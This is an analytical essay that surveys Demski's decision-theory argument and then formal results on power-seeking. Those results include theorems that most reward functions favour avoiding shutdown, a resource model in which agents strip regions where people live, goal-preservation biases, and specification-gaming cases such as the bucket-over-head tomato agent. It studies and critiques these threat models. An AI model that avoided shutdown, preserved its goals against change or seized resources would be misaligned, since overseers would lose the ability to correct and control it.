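
In 2026 Demski replied to the claim that the theories answer different questions. Demski proposed treating a decision theory as a design and testing it by putting it into a problem and calculating what happens. The problem may run the agent's decision procedure several times, including in situations that a predictor only imagines, but it can't have access to the agent's program. The test is fair only if the beliefs the problem gives the agent match what actually happens to agents of that design.

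Some familiar examples, such as the smoking lesion problem, fail this requirement. In that problem, a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. People usually say that CDT smokes and EDT doesn't. But if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, with or without the condition, so smoking can't be correlated with cancer among them. CDT agents with accurate beliefs can't face this problem, so Demski thinks it can't be used to criticise their behaviour.

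In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one even on seeing the large one empty. CDT and EDT agents would take the small box, so they find the large one empty and get $1,000. A UDT agent would leave the small box, so it finds the large one full. The result can be calculated for any agent design, and UDT's is the best.

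Demski acknowledges that UDT, unlike CDT and EDT, needs a prior in addition to what the agent knows now. These problems specify only the agent's current knowledge, so the prior has to come from elsewhere, and UDT does well only if that prior suits the problem.

The result also depends on what counts as an accurate belief. Under a stricter standard, the predictor cannot imagine an agent that wrongly believes it is in the real world. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads would then have to accept that it might be the imagined copy that the predictor consults after tails. If it assigns each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the money that the real agent gets, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, so an agent that updates in the ordinary way pays too. The probability of one half depends on how the agent counts imagined copies of itself,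 which is disputed.

Demski's last argument is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's organs work together. Advice that saves $10 after heads but loses $100 after tails sets parts of the same agent against each other. Demski allows an exception for an agent that cares only about what happens in the world where the coin landed as it really did. Such an agent's decisions after heads and after tails don't fully share a purpose, so refusing is consistent with what it wants.

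An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself is choosing a design, so Demski's test is the right one. Before the toss, an agent following CDT or EDT would choose to become an agent that pays. The test has less force against an agent that first considers the question after seeing heads. If it wants only the money it can still get, then by its own values it has no reason to pay for that toss, but it does have a reason to commit to paying before the next toss happens.

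## Theorems that most reward functions favour keeping options open

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to a "wide range" of final goals but does not specify how wide. Turner and colleagues made the claim precise for Markov decision processes. They proved that in many environments at least half of reward functions, counted in a particular way, favour the action that keeps more options open.

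### One end state against three

Suppose an agent in a hall can press a button that switches it off for good, or go through a door into a corridor. The corridor leads to a kitchen, a library and a workshop, and the agent can't leave whichever room it enters. It wants the highest average reward over an endless future, so what it collects on the way makes no difference. Only the reward of the state where it ends up counts. (In this model, an agent that is off keeps collecting whatever reward belongs to being off.)

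Let the rewards of the four end states be 10, 6, 3 and 0, in any order. There are 24 ways to assign them.

| State with the reward of 10 | Assignments | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Press the button |
| Kitchen | 6 | Go through the door |
| Library | 6 | Go through the door |
| Workshop | 6 | Go through the door |

Going through the door is best in 18 of the 24 assignments, or three quarters of them. Any four different numbers give the same result. If two states tie for the highest reward, pressing the button is never strictly better than going through the door.

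The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states. Here, the full orbit also includes permutations that move rewards in and out of the hall and the corridor. This gives 720 permutations, and three quarters of them still favour the door.

The kitchen also fails to be the best end state in 18 of the 24 assignments, and so does each of the other rooms. Being off differs from many other states because the agent can't leave it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room. Most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, but the robot may still pass through that spot on the way. Once switched off, it can't go anywhere else, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid being switched off altogether.

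### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, averages how well the agent could do from a state s under many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as the discount rate γ approaches one.

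Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has no choices, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 0.5. An agent in the corridor can pick the best of three rooms, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three draws, 0.75.

These figures assume that the agent can find the best policy. Somebody buying a lottery ticket has an available policy that picks the winning number, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses only the policies the agent would actually come up with. An agent that knew how to open only one of the three rooms would have a POWER of 0.5 in the corridor, the same as if it were off.

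POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward function gives 1 to being off and 0 to everything else, being off has a POWER of 1 and the corridor has a POWER of 0. The theorems get a general result by permuting each distribution over the states in every possible way and counting how often each state has the higher POWER.

An action that leads to more POWER needn't be optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's environments, an agent can go to a state that gives access to three end states, with a POWER of 0.75, or straight to one that gives access to only two of them, with a POWER of 0.67. The first route is a longer way to those two, so it is optimal only when the third end state is the best. When rewards are independent and uniform, the agent takes the route with less POWER two thirds of the time.

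### The theorem and its symmetry conditions

"Most" has a weak meaning in these theorems. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second, so an even split counts as "most".

The main theorem compares long-run patterns, where a pattern is the share of time that a policy eventually spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns that the agent could bring about. The theorem has two conditions:

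1. Exchanging some states in pairs turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. (D then contains a "copy" of D′.)
2. The patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

Most reward functions then favour D over D′ for an agent that maximises average reward. If D also contains a pattern outside the copy that could be uniquely best, the reverse isn't true.

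The proof works by swapping rewards. In the example, D′ is being off and D is ending up in one of the rooms. Whenever being off is strictly best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen strictly best. Different reward assignments stay different after the swap, so those that favour the button can't outnumber those that favour the door.

The first condition requires more choices, not just more states. Suppose a moving floor carries the agent around the three rooms, so that while it is on, it spends a third of its time in each whatever it does. If the four rewards are 10, 9, 8 and 0, pressing the button is best whenever being off has a reward of 10, 9 or 8, because the rewards of the three rooms then average at most about 6.3. Now 18 of the 24 assignments favour the button.

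Timing matters for an agent that discounts the future. Suppose being off has a reward of 6, the corridor 0 and the best room 10. The agent receives the reward for being off from the next step and the reward for the room from the step after, so the button is better whenever γ is below 0.6. Another result by Turner and colleagues holds at every discount rate, but it requires the futures available after one action to include a step-by-step copy of those available after the other. The example would qualify if the agent could also stay in the corridor for good. They describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. They expect the version for average reward to apply more widely, since many environments contain regularities such as several similar rooms.

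### Agents that don't optimise

The 2021 theorem guarantees only that at least half of the reward functions in each orbit favour keeping options open, although counting the assignments directly gives three quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves the stronger bound and drops the requirement that the agent act optimally.

They consider any decision rule with a setting θ, such as a utility function, that directs it towards some outcomes. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations that redirect it. Whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, each permutation must turn that setting into another permitted one that makes B more likely than A. The new settings must also all be different. It follows that in every orbit:

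number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

In the example, "off" can be exchanged with each of the three rooms, so n = 3 and at least three quarters of the settings favour either the rooms or neither side. The next table applies several rules to the 24 assignments of 10, 6, 3 and 0.

| How the agent picks an end state | Staying on more likely | Equally likely | Being off more likely |
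|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| With probability proportional to e^reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random from those with a reward of at least 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The better of two random draws | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| At random, ignoring rewards | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. The theorem covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options, provided the options have the required symmetry. That breadth makes the result robust, but it also changes what "power-seeking" means. An agent that picks at random has no interest in staying on, but it usually does because three of the four outcomes involve staying on.

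The prediction also depends on whether rewards attach to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can go down a ladder or choose one of four other actions. If rewards belong to the first action, four times as many permutations of the rewards favour one of the other four actions as favour going down. If rewards belonged to where the player ended up, and every action except going down led to death, most permutations would favour going down. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over outcomes as both more useful and more worrying than retargetability over actions.

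Retargetability requires some competence. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the game's first room, so changing the rewards of the items it might collect could not have made it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, explores well enough to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach an agent many tasks. This is plausible for training methods, but a trained agent could still have a fixed disposition to accept being switched off, which would make it like the case in the last row of the table.

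### Agents whose goals come from training

Designers choose a reward function to train an agent for some purpose, so no one expects it to be a random permutation. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for this by considering only the goals in a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

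In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. This training was consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent that is in a new situation and can't return to any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down. The agent's goal assigns rewards to the unfamiliar states, but training never tested those rewards, so Krakovna and Kramar argue that any permutation of those rewards is compatible with training. This also requires that no action available during training could have led to the unfamiliar states. Otherwise, raising their rewards might have changed how the agent acted in training. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations make it avoid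 shutdown. With three such states, the share is at least three quarters.

Here the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. With γ = 0.9 and an unrewarded corridor, entering a room is worth nine times the room's reward, while pressing the button is worth the reward of being off. With rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0, the door is now the better choice under all 24 assignments.

This depends on no reward being negative. Subtracting 11 from the reward of each end state gives −1, −5, −8 and −11. The door is now worth −9 if the best room has −1, and −45 if being off has −1. The button is better in 18 of the 24 assignments. The sign of the rewards matters here because pressing the button ends the process early.

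Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. CoinRun itself is a reason to doubt that the choice is random. The agent that ran to the end had learned to go to the end of the level, and it did the same in new levels. Randomly permuting the rewards of unfamiliar states would destroy that regularity, as it would for an agent that had learned to want the coin. The theorem therefore supports the claim that training leaves many goals open more strongly than the claim that those goals are equally likely.

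### A model based on resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had earlier formalised the same thesis without counting reward functions. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can take. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the agent's utility.

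A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Solar panels, for example, eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. If the agent is indifferent to the region and the plan needs only resources that nothing else is using, adding the plan never lowers the agent's utility. If the new resources also let the agent do something it values elsewhere, it strictly prefers to collect them.

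For example, suppose an agent values bicycles in its workshop at 10 each and could strip a garden for enough material to make two more. If it doesn't care about the garden, it strips it and gains 20. If ruining the garden would mean a loss of 25, the agent leaves it alone, but a loss of 15 would be too small to stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusion about regions where people live. Their agent trades with others only while trade brings in more resources than force or any other means would.

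This model makes a prediction about a single known goal, so it doesn't need a way to count goals. It depends instead on the assumption that the agent places little or no value on what happens in the regions it could use. It also assumes additive utility, which rules out an agent that values a workshop less when there is no garden next to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will look trivial to anybody who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful because it shows which assumptions a critic could reject.

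### From counting to probability

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations of a reward function may be much more likely than others. They think that if we know nothing about an agent's reward function, we should expect it to favour power when their conditions hold. But we do know something about it, because designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find a permutation that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but their theorem doesn't support it, because the model doesn't include designers or training.

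The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the objection with an everyday case. He could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, only 6 of the 24 permutations favour helping her. This count doesn't show that he is lucky not to be a criminal, or that he would be luckier still with more crimes to choose from, because that depends on how he came to have his values.

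His other example, Dreamland, makes the count look arbitrary. It replaces the state of being off with a network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has nine states and the corridor still leads to three rooms, three quarters of the permutations now favour Dreamland, because they put the highest reward there.

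Thorstad argues that this example is a problem whether or not agents would go to Dreamland. If they would, people could prevent the danger by offering it to them. If they would instead value all the dreams alike because the dreams are much the same, the number of states in a model isn't a good guide to what agents will do. A defender can reply that an agent that stays on can reach far more truly different outcomes in the physical world. But the defender would then have to explain which outcomes agents are likely to value differently, and counting states doesn't show that.

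Whether agents share instrumental goals also depends on the kind of goal they have. Turner has agreed that they might not share any if their utilities were defined over whole histories of the world and drawn uniformly at random. The theorems concern rewards that depend on the current state and add up over time. Turner considers these more favourable to power-seeking, because a state that gives reward once will give it again, and the agent has to survive to receive it.

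Thorstad is more optimistic about the values that capable systems will learn. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that the model could recognise a reason not to do it, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting for itself, because a system can describe the right choice without being disposed to make it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that anyone predicting disaster has to give reasons to expect a severe failure in one of them.

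### Reward and what a trained agent wants

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 post, Turner argued that training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. Reward determines how an algorithm adjusts a neural network during training, and the resulting network may pursue something else or follow habits that worked in training. We therefore can't use a theorem about which policies are optimal for a reward function to predict what a network trained on that reward will do. Turner and Tadepalli note this, and say they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals.

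A critic had earlier made the broader complaint to Turner that, in anything like the real world, an optimal policy would be a list of right answers too complicated for any agent to learn or compute. Studying such policies might therefore mislead researchers about agents that learn skills. The critic also suggested that networks might be much better at learning rules of conduct than at planning for consequences, in which case they could do well on almost any reward function without seeking power.

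Turner's first reply was that the optimal case is simpler and worth understanding before the realistic one. If people can see that staying on serves most goals better, a capable agent should see it too, even if nobody can predict exactly what it will do.

Turner later conceded that the critic had been right about optimal policies, and said that not listening had been a serious error that made the work much less useful. Turner thinks both papers mistakenly treat reward as the agent's goal, the 2021 paper very strongly and the 2022 paper less so. Turner has since added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, but still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan using their own utility function.

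That is a reasonable limit. None of these concessions affects the proofs, and Turner's first reply still works for an agent that has goals and can plan, but it is no evidence that training will produce such an agent. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of the problem by permuting the goals an agent might learn instead of the rewards used to train it, but they must also assume that it learns a goal.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to a catastrophic degree

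Thorstad divides the instrumental convergence thesis into claims of increasing strength:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

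Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Most people who pursue money don't want to rule the world. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs the claim that AI would pursue useful things such as money or power to a catastrophic degree.

The results of Turner and colleagues support Goal Realization for keeping options open, within environments that have the right symmetries. They also come closer to supporting Goal Pursuit than the bank example suggests. A reward function in their model includes everything the agent cares about, so the count includes reward functions that heavily penalise robbery. An optimal agent in the model therefore pursues the options that its complete goal favours. However, the results give no reason to think that the goals of real agents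 resemble a random draw from an orbit. Turner and Tadepalli extend the claim to less capable agents, and Krakovna and Kramar extend it to some trained ones, but both extensions still depend on how likely the different permutations are. Tarsney warns that even where agents do tend to seek power, this often won't predict their choices, because no useful notion of power ranks their options.

None of these theorems establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents. An agent with high POWER is in a good position to achieve its goals, which might include saving whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that removing people would leave the agent fewer others to interact with, so keeping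 options open might even count against removing them. Thorstad observes that avoiding shutdown helps to explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try.

The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares comes closest to a catastrophic conclusion. In it, an agent will take resources from the regions where people live if it is indifferent to those regions, can take the resources without a lasting loss, and has a use for them elsewhere. But this conclusion rests mainly on the agent's indifference to people, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that indifference.

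## What follows if an agent's desires are drawn at random

Turner and colleagues counted reward functions in Markov decision processes. Philosophers have since asked the same question in ordinary decision theory, where an agent can value whole futures in any way, without adding up rewards for individual states. They describe a decision, draw the agent's utilities at random, assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and calculate how often it picks each option. The random draw represents complete ignorance of what the agent wants, so an option that the agent picks more than an equal share of the time suits more of the goals it might have. The results bear on what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, since they concern what an agent would choose as well as what would be useful to it.

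### Three biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, represents desires by a number D(W) for each possible world W, where a world is a complete way for things to go. The draw has to meet three conditions:

1. D(W) has the same average for every world.
2. D(W) is as likely to exceed that average by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
3. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds says nothing about how much it likes others.

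Some of his results also require every D(W) to come from the same normal distribution, which the figures below assume.

A world includes what the agent did, so the agent may care about how it got a bicycle as well as whether it got one. Gallow calls such decisions "grand world" decisions and thinks real agents always face them. For example, an agent that mainly wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to get rid of humanity.

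If an agent's desires are drawn at random and it has only two options, it is provably equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Biases towards some options appear when there are more than two, or when the agent will have further choices to make later.

Suppose the agent can open one of three doors. The left door hides a kettle. The middle door hides either a radio or a lamp, and the right door either a clock or a vase, all with probability one half. Across the random draw, the three doors have the same average expected utility, but the left door's varies more. It depends on one world, whereas the others average over two worlds, and high and low values partly cancel out. In general, the spread is proportional to:

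√(Σ p²)

where p runs over the probabilities of the worlds an option may lead to. This is 1 for the left door and 0.71 for each of the others. The left door is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. It wins 36.6% of the time, and each of the others wins 31.7%. Gallow proves that this bias towards leaving less to chance holds in every grand world decision. It can only go so far, since with n options each one wins at least 1/2^(n−1) of the time, or 25% for three doors.

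An agent whose desires are drawn at random is also biased towards keeping them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between a kettle and a bicycle, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the kettle. It can reach three worlds: a kettle with its old desires, a bicycle with its old desires, and a kettle with its new ones. Each is equally likely to be the one it now likes best, so it keeps its desires with probability two thirds. Unlike the theorem about realistic agents, this calculation allows the agent to care about its desires for their own sake. But the bias comes entirely from the choice the agent retains by keeping its desires. If it would get a kettle either way, it would be equally likely to keep its desires or change them.

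*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it still has. Even if this is right, it doesn't affect the two-thirds figure, which describes how the agent ranks its options while it still has its old desires.

A bias towards having more choices later works the same way. Suppose a host offers a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when the agent takes one. Four of the five possible endings require waiting on the first day, so the agent has an 80% chance of waiting. The chance is the same whether the agent commits to a plan or works backwards from its predicted later choices.

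An outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow gives the example of a person asked for a number between one and a billion, who is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but is unlikely to pick either.

### What the model leaves out of Bostrom's list

Gallow finds a bias towards only one of the five means on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, better technology or more resources. An agent that improves its own cognition might even leave more to chance, since it may not know what it will choose afterwards.

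Favouring options that leave more choices later can mean risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most two rounds available, an agent with random desires plays at least once about 64% of the time. This is because two of its three plans involve playing, and its desires about worlds in which it dies are drawn in the same way as its desires about any others.

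Despite these results, technology and resources may still have a bias of their own in realistic decisions. Suppose an agent can fetch a tool before choosing one of two actions. Without the tool, each action leads to a coin toss between two prizes, and with it, each leads to one definite prize. The agent's four plans all have the same average value, and any plan with the tool has an even chance of beating any plan without it. But the agent fetches the tool 56% of the time, because the best plan is more likely to be one with a definite result. This figure approaches 100% as the number of later actions grows.

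Gallow can accept this as a case of his bias towards leaving less to chance. He claims that technology doesn't always make results more predictable, and that in some decisions an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to seek it. But Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Testing the thesis would require knowing which decisions real agents will face, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to them.

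### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney assumes less about the draw. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, breaks ties at random, and has utilities that meet these conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable they are.
- Every range of possible utilities has some probability.
- The agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes.

He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

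A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. At any point in a decision tree, an agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about by following some strategy, which may include tossing coins. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when this set is larger. Suppose option A gives more power than option B in some such sense. That kind of power is weakly convergent if, for every draw that meets the conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose A for every such draw, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses A with probability one.

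| A gives more power than B if | Weak | Strict | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority: every lottery B offers lies strictly inside A's set, with room on all sides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permuted inclusion: inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Permuted interiority: interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |

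An agent with a key can choose a kettle, a bicycle or nothing, while an agent without it gets nothing. The key adds options and removes none, but an agent that likes getting nothing best is indifferent to it, so convergence isn't absolute. If an agent without the key would instead get one of the three at random, the key would let it make any of them more likely. Every agent that prefers some of these outcomes to others would then take the key, and would even accept a small enough risk to get it.

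Permuted inclusion isn't strictly convergent because the extra lotteries may not change which option an agent picks. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If outcomes 1 and 2 swap labels in the lottery for going up, going down offers that lottery and one more. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so an agent with random desires is equally likely to go either way.

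Tarsney thinks these results partly support Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living one could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore the information, and all-purpose resources such as money may enlarge the set of available lotteries in every direction. He accepts that these are idealisations, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

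### Two options that power cannot rank

Many pairs of options can't be ranked by any of the four relations, and Tarsney proves that no cleverer definition could rank every pair while remaining even weakly convergent. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, the agent chooses between two powers:

- Eliminate: rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
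- Boost: give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating the bad outcome but only 5/6 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from eliminating a bad outcome and 1/2 from boosting the good one. Tarsney's conditions allow either kind of agent to be almost certain to be drawn, so they don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

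Tarsney considers measuring power by taking every set of outcomes, finding the highest probability the agent could give it, and averaging the results. This measure gives the two options the same score, so it doesn't help predict what either agent will do.

If the agent cares only about which of the four outcomes it gets, then under Gallow's conditions there is an exactly even chance that it prefers to eliminate. It has this preference if the sum of its two middle utilities is greater than the sum of its highest and lowest, and his symmetry condition makes this as likely as the reverse. Gallow's assumptions therefore yield a probability where Tarsney's yield none, but they are stronger and need to be justified.

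### When nearly absolute power is on offer

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of getting such power than about agents in a world of many rivals.

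How likely an agent is to bid for absolute power depends on its alternatives. Suppose there are very many outcomes, with utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the best is worth almost 1. The agent's bid succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the agent gets an outcome worth F. If the alternative to bidding is a single outcome, the agent bids when that outcome is worth less than p + (1 − p)F, which happens with probability (1 + p)/2. The table also includes cases where the agent could instead choose among nine outcomes.

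| Chance that the bid succeeds | Bids, if the alternative is one outcome | Bids, if it is the pick of nine | Bids, if it is the pick of nine and failure is the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 75% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 65% | 39% |

Tarsney's claim holds when success is likely and the agent has little to lose. It is much weaker for an agent that can already get most of what it wants, even if its bid would probably succeed. He mentions both qualifications and leaves the calculations to future research.

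The claim also depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include how they came about, no position offers absolute power, as Tarsney recognises, because an agent that has sought power can no longer have a quiet life in which it never did. His appeal to nearly absolute power doesn't solve this, because seeking power makes such a life impossible, not just slightly less likely. He replies, in effect, that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. That may preserve a tendency to seek power, but an agent with a strong enough aversion will refuse any amount of power.

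Seeking power does not always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza together, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer are more likely to compete. Even then, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state that seeks power need not destroy its rivals, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

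### Why the two philosophers sound further apart than they are

Gallow calls the convergence thesis "mostly false" and Tarsney tries to vindicate part of it, but their theorems don't conflict. In the Russian roulette example, the safe option keeps the agent alive but leaves it no further choices. Tarsney, in arguing for survival, assumes that staying alive keeps lotteries available, so survival has no value in either model apart from the choices that come with it.

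Part of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney comes from how they describe outcomes. In a grand world decision, two options never lead to the same world, so neither can include the other's lotteries. Inclusion and interiority, which give Tarsney his simplest results, therefore never apply, though the permuted relations still can. Tarsney illustrates permuted interiority with an agent that can either choose between outcomes 1 and 2 or accept a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. With independent normal utilities, the agent takes the first option about 70% of the time. This preference combines two biases Gallow describes, towards more choices and towards leaving less to chance.

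They also aim at different conclusions. Gallow is testing Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, which a modest bias doesn't establish. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Both are right, because a risk can be unacceptable even when it is far too small to make catastrophe the default outcome. Neither model gives the probability of a catastrophe.

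### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects to Bostrom's assumption that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. "Promotes" seems to mean that the action raises the probability of achieving the goal, but this leaves open what to compare the action with, and drawing desires at random cannot settle that.

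Comparing an action with doing nothing doesn't reliably show whether it promotes a goal. If a job applicant will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything else, doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it isn't more effective than doing nothing. Comparing an action with not performing it fails too. If a message to either the head of department or the dean would secure the job, and the applicant will write to one if not the other, writing to the head of department guarantees success. But it doesn't raise the probability of success, because the applicant would otherwise write to the dean. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

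Bostrom's argument faces a dilemma over which levels of resources it compares. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely have only those two options, and people could guarantee them a moderate option by offering a basic income. An agent with a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals give an agent no such reason. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

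Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the goal describes. On that view, extra resources don't promote the goal of counting grains of sand, since gaining them doesn't mean the agent has counted more sand. Open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are the hardest case for Sharadin, because more resources would always be useful. Sharadin replies that pursuing extreme resources is more difficult than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so it need not be the better plan.

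This is a good objection to inferring directly from "resources are useful" that "agents will pursue extreme amounts of them". It has less force against Gallow and Tarsney, whose models compare specific options. There is also a deeper disagreement over the stick of gum example. A person who wants only the gum is indifferent between all the worlds in which they get it. In Gallow's draw, an agent has zero probability of giving any two worlds exactly the same utility. After buying the gum, a random agent would still prefer some of the remaining worlds to others, and could use more resources to reach the ones it prefers. Whether easily satisfied goals are common or vanishingly rare therefore depends on how desires are drawn.

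### Whether real goals resemble a random draw

Gallow assumes the random draw for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of countless other things. Tarsney says that he has given no reason to think that real agents' goals are random or nearly random.

The draw is also less neutral than "ignorance" suggests. We normally expect an agent to value similar outcomes similarly, but Gallow's independence condition rules this out. Tarsney drops independence, but his rule about swapping utilities treats every pair of outcomes alike, so two kettles of slightly different colours can't be closer in value than a kettle and a bicycle. If the last four prizes in the five-prize game are kettles that differ only in colour, and the agent barely cares about colour, the chance that it waits on the first day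 falls from 80% to about 50%. Thorstad uses a network of harmless dream states to exploit the same weakness in the theorems about reward functions.

A random draw could give similar outcomes similar utilities, but designing it would require knowing which similarities matter to the agent, which is already information about its goals. For prediction, the relevant distribution is how often a given way of training agents produces each goal.

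The known failures of training don't look like samples from the space of all possible goals. In one case Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. A third learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then destroyed the forest in a new environment. All three, like the CoinRun agent, went wrong in ways closely tied to their training.

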